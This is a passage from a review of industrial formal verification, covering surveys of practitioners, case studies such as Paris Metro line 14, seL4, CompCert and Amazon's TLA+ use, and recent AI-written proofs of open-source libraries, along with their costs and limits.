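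The survey measured usefulness and ease of use indirectly. Gleirscher and Marmsoler inferred usefulness from respondents' intention to use formal methods, and didn't ask about benefits. They inferred poor ease of use from ratings of seven obstacles, most of which respondents considered moderate or tough. Respondents rated scalability the toughest, followed by skills and education. Tools drew the most complaints from respondents who planned to use formal methods less.

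Regulators were a minor reason for using formal methods, and personal interest was a much stronger one, as one would expect if standards only recommend them. A company's use of formal methods may therefore depend on a few enthusiasts and could end when they leave.

The obstacles date back to at least 1993, when Austin and Parkin of Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported a similar survey with 111 responses. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found their own conclusions nearly identical, except that tools had improved and Austin and Parkin had not mentioned scalability. Engineers still had trouble with the mathematics and resisted changes to their working methods, and researchers still lacked good evidence on costs and benefits.

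### Experts and interviews

In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) put 30 questions to 130 prominent specialists, including three Turing Award winners. They organized the survey for the 25th anniversary of a conference on formal methods in industry, and also published 111 position statements by the participants. These specialists can describe obstacles with authority, but they are poor judges of whether formal methods are worth the money, because most of them have built their careers on these methods.

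*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) summarizes the experts' main obstacles as a lack of expertise, tools that are hard to use, and slow performance. Many accounts of industrial use are similarly limited because they come from specialists. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes applications in several fields, but it was written by specialists at universities and at companies that use or sell formal methods, including Amazon Web Services, ASML and ClearSy.

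Brugger and colleagues looked more closely at how people use deductive proof. They approached 56 people and interviewed 30 for about an hour each, but excluded one interview from the analysis because the person had too little experience. They asked about a successful project and a failed one. Asking about failures was a good choice because published case studies seldom describe them.

These are some of the points that came up in the 29 interviews they analysed:

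| Point raised | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| How critical the software is helps decide whether proof is useful | 22 |
| Proof requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated tools are too slow | 16 |
| Proof should be combined with testing or other checks | 13 |
| Keeping proofs up to date is a problem | 12 |
| Proof needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Cost compared with benefit limits adoption | 10 |

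The numbers show how many people raised a point in an open conversation, so they don't measure how many would have agreed with it if asked. Some of the other 19 people may have agreed with the 10 who mentioned cost against benefit.

Most interviewees would reserve proof for software whose failure would have severe consequences. That supports proving a small, critical part, such as the tank's stop rule, and testing the rest. But engineers must first decide which parts are critical, usually through hazard analysis. An engineer who didn't know that calibration could disable both sensors might put the effort into proving the pump's speed control instead.

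The 11 people who wanted well-defined requirements raised a related problem. For some projects, the hardest part was turning what the users wanted into a precise specification, rather than completing the proof. Eight interviewees also found it hard to connect verified code to unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs both in specifications and where verified code meets unverified code, so the interviewees' opinions agree with direct evidence.

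Twenty-one of the 30 interviewees worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 helped develop tools they used. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be too optimistic about proof. Their complaints are therefore more convincing than their praise, since developers have little reason to exaggerate how hard their tools are to use. The researchers also point out that 27 of the interviews covered industry projects. The interviews do not show what an ordinary car engineer would think of the tools after a short course.

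The findings on expertise and cost may not last. Eight interviewees hoped that AI would write specifications or proofs, and one expected it to change the balance of cost and benefit. If proofs keep getting cheaper, they could become worthwhile for less critical software too.

### Keeping proofs and hazard analyses up to date

Findings from the interviews and the larger survey appear to conflict on how difficult it is to maintain proofs. Brugger and colleagues identified proof maintenance as one of five main barriers and found that it led practitioners to prefer verifying code that no longer changes. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, maintainability was the least difficult of the seven obstacles.

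The difference probably comes from the methods people had in mind. The survey covered every kind of formal method, including model checking, in which an engineer can often change the model and rerun the search. The interviews concerned deductive proof, in which a small change to a program can break many lines of reasoning that a person has to repair. In the survey, users of theorem proving were among those most likely to call maintainability tough, while users of model checking were less likely to, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

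The preference for stable code also conflicts with other advice from the interviews to start verification early, while it can still influence the design. Brugger and colleagues suggest agreeing on the program's structure with verification in mind from the beginning, but avoiding constant re-verification. For example, a team could settle and prove the tank's stop rule early, and let the operators' display change as often as needed.

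Hazard analyses are also hard to maintain. Gleirscher and Nyokabi cite 14 interviews with safety practitioners about working out how a design change affects safety. The practitioners felt overwhelmed by the amount of information and struggled to trust and update earlier analyses. A separate survey of 97 practitioners found that the tools for this work were inadequate.

An out-of-date proof is easier to notice than an out-of-date FMEA. If a programmer changes the tank's stop rule in a way that breaks the proof, the proof checker rejects the proof the next time someone runs it. The FMEA row that reads "none, because B still stops the pump" stays in the file until somebody rereads it. Neither would alert the team to a change in the plant itself, such as a faster pump.

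## Industrial verification projects, their results and costs

Industrial projects provide harder evidence about formal methods than surveys of engineers' opinions, because project reports often include what engineers proved, how long it took and which bugs they found. The best-known examples come from railways, aircraft, operating systems and cloud computing.

### Paris Metro line 14

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers, so software controls when trains may move and when they must brake. The supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical part using the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification and refine it in stages until it becomes a program. At each stage, a tool lists the statements that must be true for the new version to meet the requirements of the previous one. In the tank example, the first version might require only that the pump be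 off whenever the tank is full. A later version would add the sensors and the calibration rule, and the proof would fail because the controller can ignore both readings.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, reported in 2007 that the software for line 14 took 115,000 lines of B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of code. Of the 27,800 statements to prove, 92% were proved automatically. People proved the rest in about seven person-months, or roughly half an hour per statement. This excludes writing the B text, which probably took much more effort.

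Matra skipped unit tests of the proved code, and neither later tests nor the first years of service revealed a bug in it. This record is impressive, but nobody built a second version without B to show how many bugs ordinary methods would have left.

The proof covered only the program's logic. Engineers still needed safety studies of the whole line to decide what the program had to prevent. To guard against hardware faults, they ran the program on a processor that attaches check codes to its data and stops if they don't match.

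### Airbus flight software

Airbus checked flight control code with the Astrée analyser and replaced the unit tests of some critical A380 code with proofs about individual functions. Both techniques check source code, so they cannot catch errors that a faulty compiler introduces into the machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), published by the developers of Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

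According to Bernardi and colleagues, switching to CompCert cut the worst-case execution time of some Airbus programs by 12%. Worst-case execution time is the longest a program could take to run, and it matters because a flight control program has to finish each cycle before a deadline. A program with a 10-millisecond worst case would now need at most 8.8, which leaves room for new functions. Companies can also measure a speed gain more easily than they can measure accidents prevented. Aircraft makers often switch off a compiler's optimizations because they make its output harder to check against the source. CompCert's proof replaces much of that checking.

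CompCert is one of the few verified programs that researchers have tested alongside unverified competitors. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs by giving randomly generated programs to many C compilers. The latest version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested that produced no wrong code, even after about six years of computer time. They had found errors in parts of earlier versions that the proof didn't cover.

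None of these techniques would have caught the design mistakes behind the 737 MAX accidents. Engineers have to prevent such mistakes through the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the software that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Its developers proved that its C code follows an abstract specification. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), later proofs extended this result to the machine code and showed that the kernel enforces its rules on access and information flow. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) counts roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C. Other counts are lower, depending on what they include.

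The developers reported in 2009 that they had spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. Nine of those 20 went into reusable tools and methods, and the other 11 went into proving the kernel itself, five times the effort of designing and writing it. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144, or one for every 60 lines.

Most companies couldn't justify that effort for a whole product, so *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends verifying selected components. A kernel is a good choice because many programs depend on it. If the tank's controller shared a computer with the operators' display, seL4 could stop a fault in the display from overwriting the controller's memory, but it would not stop the controller from ignoring both sensors. Someone also has to decide which programs to keep apart and which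 messages to allow between them, and an STPA control diagram would be a useful starting point.

### Amazon's designs

Amazon's engineers used formal methods much more cheaply by checking designs instead of code. They wrote the designs in TLA+, a mathematical language, and ran a model checker on them. One design was for DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of data on several computers. According to the engineers' 2015 account, the model was 939 lines long and the checker found three bugs. One could lose data, but only after a particular sequence of 35 steps. With only two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion such sequences, so testing had understandably missed it. Bernardi and colleagues recount that design and code reviews had missed it too.

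Engineers at Amazon who had never used TLA+ typically learned it and got useful results within two or three weeks. They also became more willing to try ambitious designs because they could check them first. But Amazon's engineers acknowledged they had no proof that the code followed the verified design, and they knew of no practical way to model some emergent behaviour, such as feedback between overloaded computers that keeps a service slow.

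Checking the design of one component doesn't protect the others. In October 2025, DynamoDB was unavailable for about three hours in Amazon's Virginia region after a timing error in the software that maintains its network addresses left it with no address. Model checkers are good at finding timing errors, but someone has to choose which components to model. A functional FMEA could have helped with that choice, since "address missing" is an obvious failure mode to list.

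### An electronic warfare codebase

These projects had precise specifications or engineers who could write them, but most existing software has neither. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, Li, Lam and colleagues (January 2026) described an attempt at BAE Systems to introduce formal tools to engineers with no training in them. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work. The engineers wanted to rule out memory errors, deadlocks and similar flaws in C++ code.

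Model checking failed first, because the system had few models, the team found no tool that could generate them from C++, and writing them by hand would have taken too long. Deductive tools didn't need separate models, but engineers had to annotate the code with what each function assumes and guarantees. One tool needed seven lines of annotation for a five-line program that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. The engineers were used to thinking in test cases and found writing annotations frustrating. They also had little to base the annotations on, because the documented requirements described the whole system and not its individual functions. The deductive tools also couldn't handle code that called some common library functions.

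Automatic analysers were easier to run, but together they reported more than 160,000 possible flaws. Most came from a single tool, and about 40,000 were in library code that the team hadn't written. At one minute each, reading them all would take an engineer about a year and a half of full-time work. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the flaws were real, so we can't tell whether the reading would have been worthwhile.

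They also ran five tools on a 43-line program with several known bugs:

| Tool | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Cppcheck (not a formal tool) | 0 |
| Infer | 0 |
| ESBMC | 1 |
| Clang Analyzer | 3 |
| IKOS | 17 |

IKOS was the most thorough but missed a memory leak that Clang found. Infer missed several bugs that its documentation suggested it could detect, so a company that chose a tool from its list of features could be badly disappointed.

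This is one team's experience, and the people who selected the tools excluded the most demanding ones from the start. It is still valuable because reports of disappointing attempts are rare. The engineers saw some benefit in the annotations, which enforced discipline in avoiding undefined behaviour. Li and colleagues suggested having AI write the annotations.

### What AI has done to the cost

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its own code correct than have people review it, because a proof checker catches the AI's mistakes.

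Costs have since fallen quickly. A system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) reduced the work experts spent writing seL4 proofs by 71% on average. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (July 2026) estimated that having an AI agent prove all of seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals, at $12.60 each, would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. At $200,000 per person-year, the original 11 person-years would have cost $2.2 million, so the saving would have been useful but not dramatic.

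By September, researchers had used Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) puts the cost at under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental. The agents worked for 2,153 hours in response to 6,058 prompts, which had a median length of 13 words. The subscription price probably understates the cost of the computing. The agents reread 171.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of stored text, which alone would cost about $86,000 at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens. The reported cost also leaves out the time of the researchers, who made some design decisions themselves, using prompts to tell an agent which abstraction to use.

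Expert thinking played an even larger part in a project to verify an analysis for the Rust programming language. According to *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026), people wrote the definitions, the theorems and a paper proof of about 100 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then turned this into a machine-checked proof in about two weeks. The work went smoothly because people had already resolved most of the conceptual difficulties.

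Existing proofs also help. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using coding agents to move CompCert to the Lean proof language in six weeks, with the original proofs as a guide. *SeVerus* (2026) measured how much such guidance helps by removing increasing amounts of an existing proof and asking agents to rebuild it. OpenAI's Sol and Luna models rebuilt the whole proof for three small projects. For a larger project with 153 intermediate results, they rebuilt 47 and 42 respectively. For the largest, with 655, they succeeded only when almost the entire proof was left in place. The benchmark allowed few attempts at each stage of removal, so a team with more time and money would probably get further.

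### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They avoided the problem of missing specifications by reusing existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a small test program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing can show only that a program didn't crash on the inputs tried, so Anthropic and Theorem used the tests to state a stronger property, that the program doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

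Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked every step. The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 900 times as long as seL4's proofs, but length is a poor measure of difficulty when a machine writes the proofs.

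The guarantee has clear limits:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that no assertion checks |
| 239 test programs | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| One thread, with all library code built in | Several threads, or libraries loaded at run time |
| A model of RISC-V and Linux with fixed memory | Other processors and faulty hardware |

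These limits matter in practice because, as Anthropic and Theorem point out, most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load a different standard C library at run time. Claude also changed the code of some libraries to fix bugs, and the proofs for those libraries don't protect anyone still running the old version.

The most immediate benefit is finding bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing, a form of automated testing, had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is good evidence that proof finds errors that testing misses. It doesn't show how proof compares with other uses of AI, since Claude might have found many of the same bugs by reading the code. A fair comparison would give two groups of agents the same libraries and budget, and ask only one group for proofs.

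Like Astrée, this check could pass the tank's original controller. Checking that code doesn't crash suits a project on this scale because the property is the same for every library, whereas someone has to write a property specifically for the tank.

### Results from other teams

Other groups have reached similar results, so the evidence of progress doesn't come from one company alone. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. One is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the ARM machine code of the unmodified library.

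The security firm Zellic addressed another of the gaps in the 123-library project. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The complexity of glibc makes this difficult. To compare two pieces of text, it used 316 instructions on the chosen processor, while the simpler library used for RISC-V needs 14. The proof still assumes one particular processor and does not rule out a crash during startup.

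In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate parts of the standard Python interpreter into Lean, test each translation against the original, and prove properties of the translation. By November they had covered 16% of the interpreter and had 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Python has no precise written definition, so Claude copied what the interpreter does. The translations can therefore reproduce the interpreter's mistakes, and Python's developers still have to decide what the correct behaviour is.

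### Use in safety-certified software

These AI-written proofs mostly concern security, kernels and compilers. There is no well-known case of a regulator accepting one as evidence for an aircraft, a railway or a reactor. The certified examples, such as those at Airbus and on line 14, are older, and people did most of the work. MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, also used CompCert in the nuclear industry, for software that controls emergency diesel generators.

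An AI-written proof shouldn't be a serious obstacle to certification, because a regulator can rely on the proof checker. The larger problem is showing that the theorem covers the right requirement.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for verification comes mainly from successful projects, most of them written up by people who built the tools. Companies have little reason to publish failed proof attempts. The successful projects also tended to have advantages that ordinary software lacks, such as a small amount of critical code, stable requirements and a team of specialists. The 123 libraries are a partial exception because their developers didn't write them with proof in mind. But Anthropic and Theorem also had targets that Claude could not prove.

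Comparison groups are rare, and the results are mixed. The compiler experiment strongly favoured verification. In 1997, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton compared formally and informally designed parts of a British air traffic information system. They found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code, although the finished system had few faults in service. Their study was about formal specification and design more than complete proofs, so it doesn't contradict the compiler result.

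Financial return is harder still to measure. Bernardi and colleagues point out that when engineers fix a bug, the failure never happens, so there is no cost to count. They therefore also rely on the cost of software failures, which they put at $1.56 trillion in the United States for 2022. This figure does not show how much of the loss formal proof would have prevented. Much of the loss may come from mistaken requirements, stolen passwords or unfinished projects.

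A company can still make a rough estimate for one hazard. Suppose a tank overflow would cost $5 million, and the calibration error has a 1% chance of causing one each year. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a $500,000 proof would take ten years to pay for itself, while a $5,000 proof would take about five weeks. Cheaper proofs therefore make sense for many more systems. But an STPA team could find this error with an eight-row table, so a proof is worth its price mainly for errors that simpler methods miss.

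### What cheaper proofs leave to people

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, and it will probably reduce the labour of maintaining them. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), people controlled the specifications of a decompression library, and when they revised them, AI agents updated the proofs to match. If this works as well elsewhere, companies will have less reason to limit proof to code that never changes.

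People still have to spend time reviewing the specification. The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which are the most important part of the project to review because the checker cannot verify them. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, but reading the proofs would take about 18 years of full-time work.

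Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their example is persuasive. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalize one of the company's programs and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but the exercise couldn't establish that the program was correct, because nobody had independently defined its correct behaviour.

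A specification can also be accurate but omit a danger. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that encryption code computes what the published standards require. The proofs don't cover attacks that could reveal a secret key by measuring how long the program takes, so the developers test for those separately. They knew to do so because cryptographers had already identified the threat. Engineers working on a new kind of machine have to discover its dangers themselves, through hazard analysis.

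For physical systems, someone also has to measure the physical conditions that the proof describes. An agent could probably prove in minutes that the tank's repaired controller stops the pump within ten seconds of the liquid reaching the sensors, but the plant's engineers still have to find out whether ten seconds is soon enough.
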